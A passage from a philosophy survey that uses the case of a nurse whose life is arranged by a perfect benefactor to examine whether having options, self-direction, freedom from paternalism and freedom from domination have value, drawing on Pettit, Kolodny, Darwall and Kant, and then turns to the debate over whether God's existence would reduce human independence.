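Cote also proposes a measure of the final value of freedom that avoids the contradiction. A set's value is its diversity minus one, multiplied by the total quality of its options. An option's quality ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how often having it would leave a person responsible for what she does. A set with one option has a diversity of 1, so its value is always zero. Suppose each insurance option has a quality of 1, the pair of buying and skipping has a diversity of 1.5, and the set of all three has a diversity of 1.8. The pair is then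 worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the full set is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. This ranking violates only the second condition.

So the view is consistent, but it is not very plausible in the salary case. Pride in avoiding a mistake makes sense when the mistake is tempting, as dessert is for Enoch's dieter, and nobody is tempted to cut her own pay. The view also provides only a weak objection to control by a perfect benefactor. If refusing bad options has final value, the benefactor could choose the nurse's career and then offer it alongside nine worse ones for her to turn down. She would have plenty of choice by Cote's measure and still end up in the career the benefactor wanted for her.

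Cote mentions a quicker way to avoid the contradiction. Followers of David Hume hold that reason never requires anyone to prefer one thing to another, so for them no option is dominated and the insurance case can't arise. Gustafsson replies that they would then struggle to explain why being offered a second car, identical to the first except for a faulty gearbox, adds nothing. They could say it adds a little, but that brings them back to Hurka's view and its problems.

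### Can a good option take something away?

Another response is to reject the third condition and count only the options a person could rationally choose. When free insurance becomes available, the number of such options falls from two to one. On this view, the benefactor's gift of a third post reduces the nurse's freedom of choice, which fits the feeling that it has taken a decision away from her.

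Gustafsson objects that the loss in the value of choice could be far larger than the gain from the new option. Free insurance might be only very slightly better than whichever of the other two options a person prefers, while people differ strongly over buying and skipping. If the choice between buying and skipping was worth 10 and free insurance improves the outcome by 1, adding it makes things worse overall by 9. It would be strange for a liberal to say that giving someone another good option, with everything else unchanged, had made her situation worse.

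This objection is strong for insurance, which few people want to agonise over, but weaker for careers. Sugden says of a similar case that the larger set of options serves a wider range of possible tastes but offers less scope for significant choosing. In an earlier paper with a related theorem, he and Peter Jones concluded that people mean two things when they value choice: having options that would suit many reasonable preferences, and having to make significant decisions.

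Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns for the total of these values. But it isn't clear why the total should meet all five conditions when neither part does. Free insurance suits more preferences than paid insurance even when each is the only option, so the first value breaks the fourth condition. The value of significant choosing breaks the third, because a gift can make a decision trivial. Each condition looks obvious when we think of a value that fits it, which may be why all five seem hard to deny.

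### A life is more than a series of option sets

Self-direction may depend on how a person chooses and lives rather than on which options she has. Suppose two nurses are choosing between the same two posts. One thinks about what each would mean for her family and her patients, and the other tosses a coin. The first nurse has done more to shape her own future, although both had the same options. Gustafsson's argument concerns only the value of the freedom that a set of options offers at the time, and he explicitly leaves out any freedom an option might bring later. *Autonomy and Options*, by contrast, treats autonomy as a pattern of living that extends over a whole life or a large part of it. A woman who marries loses some options, but she may still be directing her life as much as before.

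On this view, options matter because they are part of a larger whole that has value. Suikkanen's *Consequentialist Options* follows Gerald Dworkin in calling this constitutive value and illustrates it with a poem. A computer might produce the same words at random, but the poet's version is more valuable because she chose them from many others to express her thoughts. The value belongs to the whole that includes the choice, the thoughts and the poem. Someone who accepts this view concedes Gustafsson's conclusion that having options isn't good for its own sake, but can still hold that a self-directed life is.

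Gustafsson could try to extend his argument to whole lives. Suppose that at every turning point a benefactor offers the nurse a job, a city or a partner slightly better, by her own standards, than the best she could have found herself. She is always free to refuse but never has a reason to, and her life goes a little better at each stage. She also never has to decide whether her patients matter more to her than her children, because each offer is good for both. If this makes her life less self-directed, then adding good options has made her life worse in one respect, and a defender of self-direction has to give up the third condition for lives as a whole.

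That is easier to accept for a life than for an insurance policy. If the value lies in the pattern, losing one decision out of fifty might not harm her at all, while losing all fifty might harm her a great deal. The defender has to admit that at some point in the series the welcome gifts began to do some harm, even if neither the nurse nor the benefactor could say which gift was the first to do so.

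## Respect for persons and freedom from a master

Even if the nurse's arranged life lacks nothing of value, she could still have a complaint against the benefactor who arranged it. Similarly, a stranger who lets himself into her flat while she is at work and mends a dripping tap leaves her better off, but he has no right to be there.

Complaints of this kind rest on a person's claim against others, not on the idea that self-direction is a good everyone has reason to increase. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines that if you interfered with one person's autonomy, the sight would shock somebody else out of interfering with a third person's in exactly the same way. There will be one interference whatever you do, so if autonomy is only a good, you have no reason to hold back. But if the first person has a claim against you, you should leave her alone.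 Similarly, a benefactor who took over the nurse's life to make two other people more self-directed would wrong her, even though total self-direction would increase.

There are two arguments that people have such a claim. One is that the benefactor fails to respect the nurse's authority over her own life, and the other is that it is her master. In Darwall's example of disrespect, a middle-aged woman goes back to live with her parents, who urge her over her protests to eat her broccoli. They treat her as a child, but they aren't her masters, because they can't make her eat it. Suppose instead that an employer could fire a woman for speaking out about politics, but he thinks her political judgement is better than his own and would never do it. He doesn't disrespect her, but he is still her master, because she speaks only because he lets her.

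### Kant's fatherly ruler

Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), imagines a government that cares for its people as a father cares for his children. The subjects would have to behave passively, as if they couldn't tell what was useful or harmful to them. They would rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" and objects to it even if the ruler is benevolent. According to *Despotism*, a reference entry on Kant's uses of the word, he elsewhere applies the word to rulers who both make and carry out the laws. The fatherly despot's fault is that he treats the country as his property and its citizens as children.

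One of Kant's reasons is that people disagree about what happiness is, so it can't be the basis of a law for everyone. This is a good argument against imposing one idea of happiness on a whole country, but a perfect benefactor could give each person what that person considers happiness. Kant's other reason, which does apply to such a benefactor, is that the purpose of law is to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, not to make people happy. If so, a ruler's talent for making people happy gives him no right to compel them.

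Kant also denies that people can sign themselves over to a ruler. He argues that someone who agreed to have only duties and no rights would lose the right to make contracts, which would invalidate the agreement itself. This does not seem to follow, since a cheque that empties a bank account is still valid. If Kant is right, however, the nurse could hire a benefactor but could not permanently give up her power to dismiss it.

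Kant's own politics gave people less independence than these principles suggest. He denied the vote to women, servants and labourers, and held that nobody may coerce the head of state. He considered a law just if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. This test gives the ruler a reason to respect his subjects, but he applies it himself, so they depend on his willingness to do so.

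### A person as a sovereign state

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg argues that each person has authority over her own life, as a sovereign state has within its borders. A state keeps this right even if its neighbours would govern it better. A neighbour that sends soldiers across the border without permission to repair a bridge violates the state's sovereignty, however badly the bridge needed repair. Feinberg thinks personal sovereignty is equally strict, so even a small intrusion into a person's domain violates it.

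Because the right covers only a person's own domain, it is clearest for choices that mainly affect her. The nurse's savings also matter to her children, so they might have a complaint if she gambled the money away. For Feinberg, the right also protects only choices voluntary enough to count as hers. He draws on Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the man doesn't know the danger and there is no time to warn him, we may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

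A perfect benefactor always knows something relevant that the nurse doesn't, so it could try to use this exception to override every choice she makes, as if each were a step onto an unsafe bridge. But it usually has time to warn her. If it tells her that she will regret leaving the ward and she still wants to go, she is no longer ignorant of the danger, and on Feinberg's view the decision is hers.

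### What is insulting about paternalism

In a 2000 article, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains why even a harmless intrusion can be insulting. She argues that a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or action for another person's, in a matter that is legitimately hers to control, because he regards his own as superior. He can do this without restricting her freedom. Suppose a friend asks you to help him put up some shelves. Refusing because you are tired isn't paternalistic, but if you refuse because you think he relies on other people too much, you have taken charge of his character, even though he is still free to build the shelves.

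Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism partly by its motive, a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance her own interests. He thinks paternalism is normally wrong because it denies her standing as a free and equal citizen who can form and pursue her own plans.

Darwall bases the complaint on authority instead. He thinks the parents with the broccoli have probably misjudged what is good for their daughter, but would be disrespecting her even if they were right. Her wishes should settle the matter, but her parents treat them as one more fact about her welfare. He contrasts this with caring for a small child, whose protests against healthy food may carry little or no weight of their own. Parents should still consider how unpleasant the child will find the meal, but they don't owe her the final decision.

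Darwall's distinction also helps explain why people sometimes describe respect for a person's wishes as concern for her welfare. Someone can care deeply about the state of the planet long after her death, although it is hard to see how its future could benefit her much. Darwall suggests that when people want policies to follow citizens' preferences, it is often because they think citizens should have a kind of vote in matters that concern them. A perfect benefactor could give the nurse the greatest possible welfare without giving her that vote.

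### When the controller really does know better

A perfect benefactor correctly believes that its judgement is better than the nurse's. Beliefs about someone's abilities are not usually insulting if they are true and well-founded. A radiologist doesn't insult the nurse by believing that he reads scans better than she does. So if paternalism is wrong only because it involves an unfair belief about another person's competence, a perfect benefactor does nothing wrong. Enoch rejects theories on which paternalism is wrong because of a faulty belief of this kind.

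A defender of Quong's view could say that the benefactor insults the nurse by treating her as unfit to run her own life, not merely by ranking her below itself. But the benefactor might consider her exceptionally sensible and still take over because it would do even better. An account based on negative judgements therefore gives the weakest objection to the most capable and generous controllers.

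Darwall's account does better on the test because it separates authority from knowledge. Suppose a political scientist knows which candidate would best serve the nurse's own aims. He may advise her, but he may not fill in her ballot, however much he knows about politics. If he fills it in anyway, he disrespects her by treating her vote as his to cast, even if he is right that he would vote better on her behalf.

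A large difference in ability seems to give parents authority over small children, and it is hard to explain why a large enough difference wouldn't also give the benefactor authority over adults. If its judgement is as far above the nurse's as hers is above a four-year-old's, perhaps it may overrule her as she overrules the child. The usual reply is that people need to reach only a certain level of competence to gain authority over their own lives. A brilliant professor, for example, has no more right to run the nurse's life than an average one has. The benefactor could answer that human beings set this level where it suits them, and that a being like itself would set the level higher.

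The defender needs to justify the level, and one reasonable justification is that an adult can follow the reasons for and against her choices and answer for them to other people, even if the benefactor does both much better. A four-year-old can't yet do either. This justification supports the nurse's authority over her job and her marriage. It gives less support to her authority over choices whose consequences she couldn't grasp even after a patient explanation, because in those cases she is more like the four-year-old.

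Philosophers also disagree about how strong the complaint is. Cholbi (2016) treats an act's paternalism as a powerful but not always decisive reason against it. He thinks it would be remarkable if even enormous benefits could not justify paternalism. Feinberg's comparison with states suggests a stricter rule, at least for fully voluntary choices that affect only the person who makes them.

### The kindly master

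The objection to having a master doesn't depend on what he thinks of us. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces it to the Romans, who contrasted the free citizen with the slave. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a slave whose master is gentle, lets him do almost anything, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans considered this slave unfree simply because he had a master.

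Pettit is a leading member of the republican school of political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his definition, someone interferes in a choice if he removes an option, replaces it with a different one, for instance by attaching a penalty, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He dominates a person in that choice if he can interfere more or less at will. The argument about the kindly master then runs as follows:

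1. A person is free in a choice only if she doesn't need anyone's permission to make it as she wishes.
2. If someone else can interfere in the choice at will, she can make it as she wishes only with his permission.
3. The kindly master can interfere at will in whatever his slave does.
4. So the slave is unfree, even though the master never interferes.

By the same reasoning, the nurse is unfree if a perfect benefactor can override her at will. This gives her grounds for complaint only if people have a claim not to be unfree in this way. Pettit thinks the complaint is beyond doubt when the power extends to a person's basic liberties, the choices that people in her society need to flourish. His examples for our society include managing one's own affairs, moving house and associating with others.

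The slave in this story may direct his own future very well. He can understand his situation, his master lets his choices take effect, and nobody has planned where he will end up. Frankfurt's Black, by contrast, knows what he wants Jones to do and is waiting to make sure Jones does it. The slave's complaint is that his self-direction depends on his master's permission, not that he has lost it.

Slavery is a poor test of this argument because so many other things are wrong with it. The law lets even a kindly master sell his slave, and other people despise the slave whatever the master thinks of him. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add the example of nineteenth-century wives, whom the law left largely at the mercy of their husbands. A wife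 was better off with a kind husband than with a cruel one, but they argue that even then she could exercise her freedoms only while he remained well disposed. The employer who would never fire anyone is a better test because he has much less power. We also react less strongly to him, which suggests that the idea of slavery itself causes part of our reaction to the kindly master.

### Is it enough that someone could interfere?

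*Being Free, Feeling Free* describes an objection from critics of the first premise, who think that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is and that the mere possibility of interference doesn't reduce it. A perfect benefactor is reliable by definition. If we also suppose that it will never overrule the nurse, the probability of interference is zero, and these critics would call her completely free.

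Pettit replies that we have two separate reasons to object to someone having power over us. The first is that he might use it, and this reason weakens as that becomes less likely. The second is that he has the power at all, which remains true even if he is very unlikely to use it. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks we object to the power itself only out of habit, acquired from living with masters who did use their power.

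The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking, including our objections to paternalism, comes from a concern not to be anyone's inferior. He takes the objection to republicanism further, accusing republicans of caring about mere possibilities. If all other people, in every group they could form, wanted to encroach on you, they would plausibly succeed, so he concludes that on the republican definition everyone always has a master. A law that protected you from one group would not help against a larger one. If he is right, nobody could ever achieve freedom from domination.

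Pettit answers that an agent dominates you only if it exists and is already able to interfere with you as it wishes. He thinks the possibility that such an agent might come to exist is not domination. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. If each of them knows that the others would back him up if he ordered you to leave, the group already has power over you. If none of them knows this, the group might gain that power but doesn't have it yet. Kolodny responds that in the second case, the racists would probably learn that the others would back them up. Pettit accepts this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to develop.

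Pettit's reply is enough in the case of the nurse's benefactor, because the benefactor is a single agent that already has its power and knows it, rather than a conspiracy that might form. But the reply doesn't show that the benefactor's unused power is bad for the nurse or wrongs her.

### Power or inferiority?

Kolodny's other criticism is that the idea of domination conflates two worries. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes them as a concern to be safe from invasion and a concern about social hierarchy. If the kindly master will never hurt his slave, the slave is safe, and the remaining objection is that one man ranks below another.

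Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, discussed in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025), is a cleaner test of this than slavery. The giant is strong enough to do as he likes with a community but has no wish to, so he moves to a nearby hill. Republicans generally hold that he dominates the villagers because he could come back, but Kolodny doesn't think they are his inferiors. The giant seems less objectionable than the kindly master, and the most obvious difference is that he has left the community and has no rank in it. This counts in favour of Kolodny's diagnosis.

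Icardi defends republicans by borrowing a narrower definition of domination from Dorothea Gädeke. A mugger who happens to find you alone in a park has power over you until someone else turns up. Gädeke doesn't count this as domination unless a lasting social structure puts people like him above people like you, as sexist norms put men above women. Kolodny answers that this turns domination into social hierarchy, which he had already said was what mattered.

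As Pettit reads Kolodny, a powerful person subordinates a weaker one only if he uses or welcomes his power, or if she submits to it, for instance by being afraid of him or grateful for his restraint. Both must also be individual human beings, because Kolodny thinks it is a mistake to rank a person below a collective body. A benefactor that worked unseen and took no pleasure in its position might therefore not subordinate the nurse, and one that wasn't an individual human being could not. Pettit's own account can count both benefactors as masters. He holds that someone can have a master without knowing it and realise only afterwards that she was unfree.

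Pettit illustrates the disagreement with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of their time give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit says that, on Kolodny's view, Torvald would solve Nora's problem by being entirely kind to her and perhaps regretting his power. This isn't quite fair to Kolodny, since Nora might still submit by feeling grateful. But even if she felt neither fear nor gratitude, she couldn't do anything important that Torvald decided to forbid, and it seems reasonable for her to want the law changed. Pettit explains this complaint better, because Nora can have it without feeling inferior to anyone.

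### A benefactor that cannot act badly

Lovett and Pettit say that benevolence isn't enough for freedom because the kindly master might change his mind. They say people need protection that would hold even if the powerful came to want something else. But if the benefactor's character could never change and it were unable to want anything bad for the nurse, protection against a change of heart would be pointless.

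One could argue that such a benefactor has no power to harm her. It may have the strength, but if it could never decide to use that strength against her interests, she could never suffer for having trusted it. A republican could reply that it would still succeed if it wanted to harm her. That reply is weak because it concerns something that can't happen. Pettit himself counts only a power that an agent really has as domination, and thinks the mere possibility that someone might gain such a power should concern us only as far as it is probable.

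The republican's better reply is that a benefactor that is unable to act badly can still interfere. When the nurse asks to leave the ward for a year, the benefactor refuses because she would regret it. It could not have refused out of spite, but she still needed its permission. Its goodness limits its reasons for overruling her but gives her no say in whether it does so. If it couldn't overrule her at all, she would need nobody's permission, and it would be her adviser or her servant.

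This reply holds only if the benefactor overrules her for her own good, or is at least ready to. If it can act against neither her wishes nor her interests, it lacks the power that makes someone a master. Whether this applies to a perfectly good God depends partly on what God could do to people for their own good.

### Rules that the subjects control

If a benefactor binds itself by rules, such as a promise never to choose anyone's spouse, but can drop them whenever it likes, the nurse depends on its will as much as before. Pettit sees the same problem with officials who follow good principles only because they choose to. In his view, their power stops being a master's power when the people they govern hold them to the rules.

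He explains how this could work by distinguishing three powers a state might have: to force people to stay, to treat individuals as it likes, and to choose laws for everybody as it likes. A constitution that the people uphold can guarantee the right to leave. Stable general laws and independent courts can stop officials from singling people out. Elections, protests and legal challenges can give citizens some control over which laws the state makes.

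No citizen will get her way every time, so Pettit proposes a test for whether such a system protects each of them. If the state decides to build a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have made the same decision even if nobody in authority had been hostile to her. A perfect benefactor is never hostile, so everything it decides would pass this part of the test. The test therefore distinguishes a free people from the subjects of a perfect benefactor only if we add Pettit's other requirement, that citizens share control of the system on equal terms.

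Kolodny, following Thomas Simpson, objects that people who can control the state are themselves a new master, because they could turn the state on any individual just by ceasing to restrain it. Pettit replies that citizens are more like drivers than a single planner. Drivers all keep to the rules of the road because each expects the others to do so. They can avoid collisions together in this way, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This reply is convincing against the danger that everyone will suddenly turn on one person, but less convincing against a permanent majority, which can use ordinary elections to burden the same minority year after year. To protect that minority, Pettit would have to rely mainly on the courts and the constitution.

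Republicans also disagree about who has to check the power. Lovett and Pettit report that some require the person herself to have direct or indirect control, while others accept control by people who take her side, or suitable legal constraints. If a benefactor were bound by good rules that neither it nor anyone else could change, it would dominate the nurse on the stricter view, because she has no say in the rules, but it might not on the more relaxed view, because it couldn't exceed its limits whatever it wanted. The relaxed view seems right if the rules reserve her main decisions to her. But if they only require the benefactor to maximise her welfare, it can still overrule her whenever it judges that best, so she needs its permission as much as before.

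### Complaints that don't depend on a worse life

The table shows whether each of the two complaints applies in several lives, and whether the person shapes her own future. In the last row, the nurse gets by luck everything the benefactor would have arranged.

| The case | Does someone disrespect her authority? | Does someone have unchecked power over her? | Does she shape her own future? |
|---|---|---|---|
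| Parents nag their grown daughter about food | Yes | No | Yes |
| An admiring employer could fire her for her opinions but never would | No | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect benefactor runs her life without asking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luck gives her the same arranged life | No | No | No |

In the first two cases, a woman has a complaint even though she directs her own life, so neither complaint is the same as a complaint about losing self-direction. Neither applies to the lucky life, so if that life still lacks something, we need the claim that self-direction is a good to explain what is missing.

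Her consent can also remove the complaints without removing the loss of a good. If she freely hires the benefactor and can dismiss it at any time, both complaints disappear, although she no longer shapes her own future. But if it takes over without asking, she can admit that it has given her a better life than she would have made for herself and still object that it had no right to take over.

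## Living under a perfectly good God

A perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God would never misjudge the nurse, neglect her or turn against her. If people would still lose something because he exists, the loss can't be due to any fault in him.

### Should we want God to exist?

Whether God exists is a different question from whether his existence would be a good thing. The nurse might be an atheist who wishes she were wrong, because she would like to see her dead patients again. Or she might believe in God and regret some of what follows from his existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* uses "pro-theism" for the view that God's existence does or would make things better, and "anti-theism" for the view that it does or would make them worse.

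The recent debate grew out of a remark by the atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel in *The Last Word* (1997). He wrote, "I hope there is no God!" and added that he didn't want the universe to be like that. He didn't explain what would be bad about it. Kahane (2011) offered some reasons in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, and much of the later literature responds to him.

Both views can be about the world as a whole or about one person's life, and about how things go overall or only in some respect. The philosopher Colin McGinn, for example, would have liked religion to be true because he wants immortality and justice for the virtuous and the wicked. But he finds it oppressive to think of a presence watching his every thought. He seems to believe that God would make things worse in one respect but better overall. Someone who thinks self-direction is a basic good could agree with him, because if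 God's existence reduced people's self-direction, it would make their lives worse in that respect, even if it made them better overall.

Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to compare a world with God to a world without God. Many theists think God could not have failed to exist, so for them a world without God is impossible. One answer is that we can reason about impossible things. When Bugs Bunny picks up a hole in a cartoon and throws it onto a wall, we know that he can now jump through it. Another answer is to compare ways the world might be for all we know, which is enough for anyone who isn't certain whether God exists.

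### Watched, dependent and part of a plan

Kahane objects to things that God's existence would make unavoidable, not to any wrongdoing by God, and argues that people would be better off without them. An all-knowing God can't help knowing the nurse's private thoughts, for instance, so he isn't to blame, but she has still lost her privacy. Kraay and Dragos (2013), in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, identify four goods that Kahane thinks people could not fully have if God existed: understanding of the universe, privacy, independence in their existence, and moral autonomy.

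Kahane (2018), in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped*, gives most weight to independence. If God exists, people owe him their existence, depend on him from moment to moment, have a part in his plan and rank far below him. Kahane compares this to a childhood that never ends. The Catholic writer Peter Kreeft welcomes the comparison, since he thinks people will be happy children even in heaven, but Kahane thinks adults should want to grow up.

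Most of these losses have little to do with steering one's own future. The nurse could choose her job freely even if someone knew her every thought. Depending on God from moment to moment wouldn't take decisions away from her, just as depending on air doesn't. God's rank and power raise the complaint about having a master, but she could have a master and still direct her whole life. His mysteriousness matters more, because steering requires some understanding. As Kraay and Dragos point out, God's existence need not stop people from understanding the natural world. But if the nurse's choices also affect an eternal afterlife in ways she can't foresee, she doesn't understand their most important consequence.

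God's plan is the greatest threat to self-direction. The philosopher Kurt Baier argued in a 1957 lecture, "The Meaning of Life", that being given a purpose by someone else would be degrading. He distinguished the purposes people have when they act for reasons from the purpose a tool has because somebody made it for a job. If you ask a man in a servant's uniform at a garden party what he is for, you insult him, because you treat him as a gadget whose own aims hardly count. Baier thought the traditional Christian picture puts everybody in this position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which parents have a child merely to produce an accomplished musician or get more help on the farm.

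How degrading it is to be made for a purpose depends on the purpose. Parents who have a child because they want to love someone and see her flourish also have a purpose, and few people would find that insulting. Kahane quotes a Catholic catechism which teaches that God made people to know, love and serve him, and to be happy with him for ever. The nurse could do all of that as a nurse, a teacher or a cellist. Kahane replies that even if she may reject her part in the plan, she would lose something by doing so, so she is never free of its pressure. But the needs of a sick parent would put pressure on her too, and she would still decide what to do about them.

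God's plan takes away a person's room to steer her life only if he has arranged for her to end up in the same place whatever she was inclined to do. Some theists believe something close to this, because they hold that God directly causes everything that happens. Others believe that he leaves a great deal open. God's power, knowledge and goodness don't settle which view is right. His existence alone therefore doesn't rule out people steering their own lives, and whether they can depends on how he chooses to use his power.

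Kraay and Dragos also question whether it is always bad to be subordinate. They point out that only extreme anarchists object to every law, and that children are properly subordinate to their parents. Kahane answers that children grow up, so their case doesn't dispel the worry about being treated as a child forever. He accepts that people without God still depend on one another, but says they depend on their moral equals, and that humanity as a whole is not subject to anyone else's will. This is a good reply about status, but it doesn't settle how much people could actually decide under God, which might be more than under an intrusive government of their equals.

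### A heaven without a ruler

Another of Kahane's arguments comes close to comparing two lives that differ only in self-direction. The benefits people hope for from God, such as immortality and cosmic justice, don't seem to require God. Karma could give good and bad deeds their proper consequences without anyone administering them, and an afterlife could exist without a ruler. So for any good world that contains God, there could be a godless world with most of the same benefits and none of the subordination. Kahane concludes that people who want eternal bliss should wish for "eternal blissful independence".

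Many believers would say Kahane has left out the best part of heaven, which is being with God. He doesn't find this attractive and thinks other atheists can disregard it too. But then the comparison is fair only for people who share his tastes. A believer who prefers the heaven with God may value independence as much as Kahane does, but think the heaven without God lacks something more important.

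Karma also determines what happens to people as firmly as a divine judge would, and they have no say in its rules. Someone who prefers it to God's justice is probably objecting to having a ruler, much as most of us would mind the life the nurse arranged less if luck had produced it. A better test of whether people value self-direction would compare two equally happy heavens without God. In one, people have to decide what to make of eternity, and in the other, everything turns out the same whatever they do. Many people would prefer the first, but their reason would have nothing to do with God.

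### Worship and moral judgement

James Rachels argued that autonomy gives us a reason to deny that God exists, not just to hope that he doesn't. He first published the argument in 1971. A later version, which Rachels set out in *God and Moral Autonomy*, runs as follows:

1. Nothing can count as God unless it deserves worship.
2. Nothing could deserve worship, because worshippers have to stop acting as autonomous moral agents.
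3. So there can't be a God.

Rachels explains worship by comparing it with the ceremony in which an English prince kneels before the queen and swears loyalty. The ceremony matters mainly because the prince accepts a role and its duties. Worshippers likewise accept the role of God's child, which comes before all their other roles and commits them to unlimited obedience. When God ordered Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, Abraham prepared to do it, against his own wishes and what he would otherwise have thought right. But a moral agent's first commitment is to do what she herself believes is right.

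One objection is that a perfectly good God commands only what is right, so obedience and conscience never conflict. Rachels replies that we can't tell whether a being is perfectly good without judging for ourselves whether his commands are right. If a command seems wrong by our best judgement, we have reason to doubt that it came from God. This reply is convincing against someone who would suspend her own judgement from the start. But the nurse might use her judgement to conclude that God is trustworthy, and then obey a command she doesn't understand. Rachels allows people to follow an adviser blindly when they are too ignorant or inexperienced to judge, and everyone is ignorant compared with God.

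The second premise is therefore true only if worshippers promise to obey even when they are reasonably confident that a command is wrong. Many believers would deny that they have promised this. In another story that Rachels discusses, God intends to destroy Sodom and Gomorrah. Abraham persuades him to spare the cities if they contain fifty righteous people, then bargains him down to ten. Rachels points out that Abraham apologises as he bargains, which suggests that he thinks it improper, yet God grants every request.

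Kahane finds the argument unpersuasive as a proof that God doesn't exist, but stronger as a reason to wish that he didn't. Even then, the argument is about who decides what is right, not who decides how a person's life goes. A worshipper who obeyed every command could still choose her own work, home and husband if God gave no commands about them.

### Could a good God make things worse overall?

Kraay and Dragos give a general argument against the view that God's existence would make the world far worse overall. Many philosophers hold that a perfectly good God would permit an evil only if there were no other way to obtain a sufficiently important good or prevent a sufficiently serious evil. On this view, if the loss of independence is an evil, God must have had such a reason for permitting it. Kraay and Dragos conclude that the loss can't make the world far worse overall. They call this a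 "judo move" because it turns the force of any complaint about God against the person who makes it.

Several philosophers took this to show that anti-theism is incoherent as a view about how things are overall. Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that the argument confuses two comparisons. He illustrates this with invented values for four possible worlds:

| | People exist | People don't exist |
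|---|---:|---:|
| God exists | 10 | 5 |
| God doesn't exist | 14 | 1 |

God can choose between a world with people, worth 10, and a world without them, worth 5. He is right to create people, even though they lose some privacy and independence. A world with people but no God would be worth 14, but he can't choose it because he can't create a world in which he never existed. His decision can therefore be perfectly good even though people would have been better off without him. Similarly, parents who expect their child to face some hardship can be right to have her, even if we can imagine her being born into an easier life with another family.

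Kahane adds that something can make a life worse without being an evil. People would perhaps live better lives if they could fly, but being unable to fly isn't an evil. If people's lack of independence under God is like this, the principle about permitting evils doesn't apply to it.

His reply also works against a related argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that anti-theism implies atheism, because a perfectly good God would always bring about what is better rather than what is worse. But even an almighty God can choose only among worlds that contain him, so he could not bring about a world without God, even if that world would be better.

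Kahane has shown that anti-theism is consistent, but not that it is true. If he had used 8 instead of 14, God's existence would have made the world with people in it better. To decide which number is closer to the truth, we would need to know how much independence is worth compared with God's own value and everything he would provide. Kahane himself thinks the view that God would make the world as a whole better is still promising. The judo move doesn't undermine the more modest claim that people would lose something of value, because they would still lose it even if God had a good reason for the loss.

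### Would it rob some lives of meaning?

God might make some people's lives worse even if he made the world better overall. Kahane (2011) suggested that some people have built their whole identity around independence, understanding, privacy and solitude. If God exists, they can never fully have what they are striving for, and their lives might lose their meaning. Penner (2015) formalizes this suggestion in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*. In outline, the argument is that it is rational for someone to prefer that God not exist if his existence would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life, and that this is true of some people, so they can rationally prefer that he not exist.

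Klaas Kraay asked Penner to suppose that God's existence would make a woman's life meaningless but guarantee her children eternal happiness. It would seem very selfish of her to wish that God didn't exist. Penner answers that if her children's happiness gives her life meaning, then her life isn't meaningless. If it doesn't, he says, we would have to ask whether a perfectly good God would treat anyone like this. His answer makes the case less clear, but it doesn't remove the worry that a person can have good reasons to want something that is bad for her.

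Penner rejects the argument on other grounds. People are often wrong about what would make their lives meaningful. Someone may achieve everything she wanted and find that it makes her life feel less worth living. The argument therefore shows at most that her preference is reasonable given her beliefs, not that God would deprive her of a meaningful life. Penner also thinks these goods may be better in moderation. A person can be highly independent even if God exists, and it isn't obvious why she should want to be *completely* independent of a perfectly good being.

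Kirk Lougheed responds that Penner could use our fallibility against the argument only by denying that goods such as independence can contribute to a meaningful life, which most people don't want to do. But we can accept that independence contributes to a meaningful life and still doubt that a life needs unlimited independence. Kraay and Dragos add that an impossible goal need not make a life meaningless. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent much time trying to prove that π is a fraction, which it isn't. They imagine a man, "Schmobbes", who devotes his whole life to this proof, and think his life could still be rich and meaningful.

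These replies defeat the claim that God would rob such lives of meaning. They don't show that the people living them would lose nothing, since Schmobbes would presumably have liked his proof to work.

### Can a believer regret God's existence?

In *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, Ballard (2024) argues that if anti-theism is true, then what most practising believers believe about God is false. Jackson (2025), in *Anti-Theists cannot have Theistic Faith*, reports that Ballard compares religious faith to marriage as the Bible understands it. Although people believe plenty of things they wish weren't true, Ballard thinks that in both faith and marriage they can't remain fully devoted to someone who they think makes their lives worse overall.

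Jackson's own argument is that a person can have faith that something is so only if they view it positively in some way. Nobody has faith that there was a global pandemic, for example, although everyone believes it. Someone who wants God not to exist, approves of that wish and thinks God's existence makes things worse overall normally can't have faith that God exists. Jackson allows a few exceptions, such as a person who is convinced by the arguments for anti-theism and wishes she weren't.

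Jackson thinks faith is compatible with the view that God makes things worse in some respect. A woman might wish she had more privacy and independence and still be glad, on balance, that God exists. So a believer can accept that self-direction is a basic good, and even that God's existence leaves her with less of it, without giving up her faith. She would have to give up her faith only if she thought the loss outweighed everything she gained.

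### A good God who leaves people room

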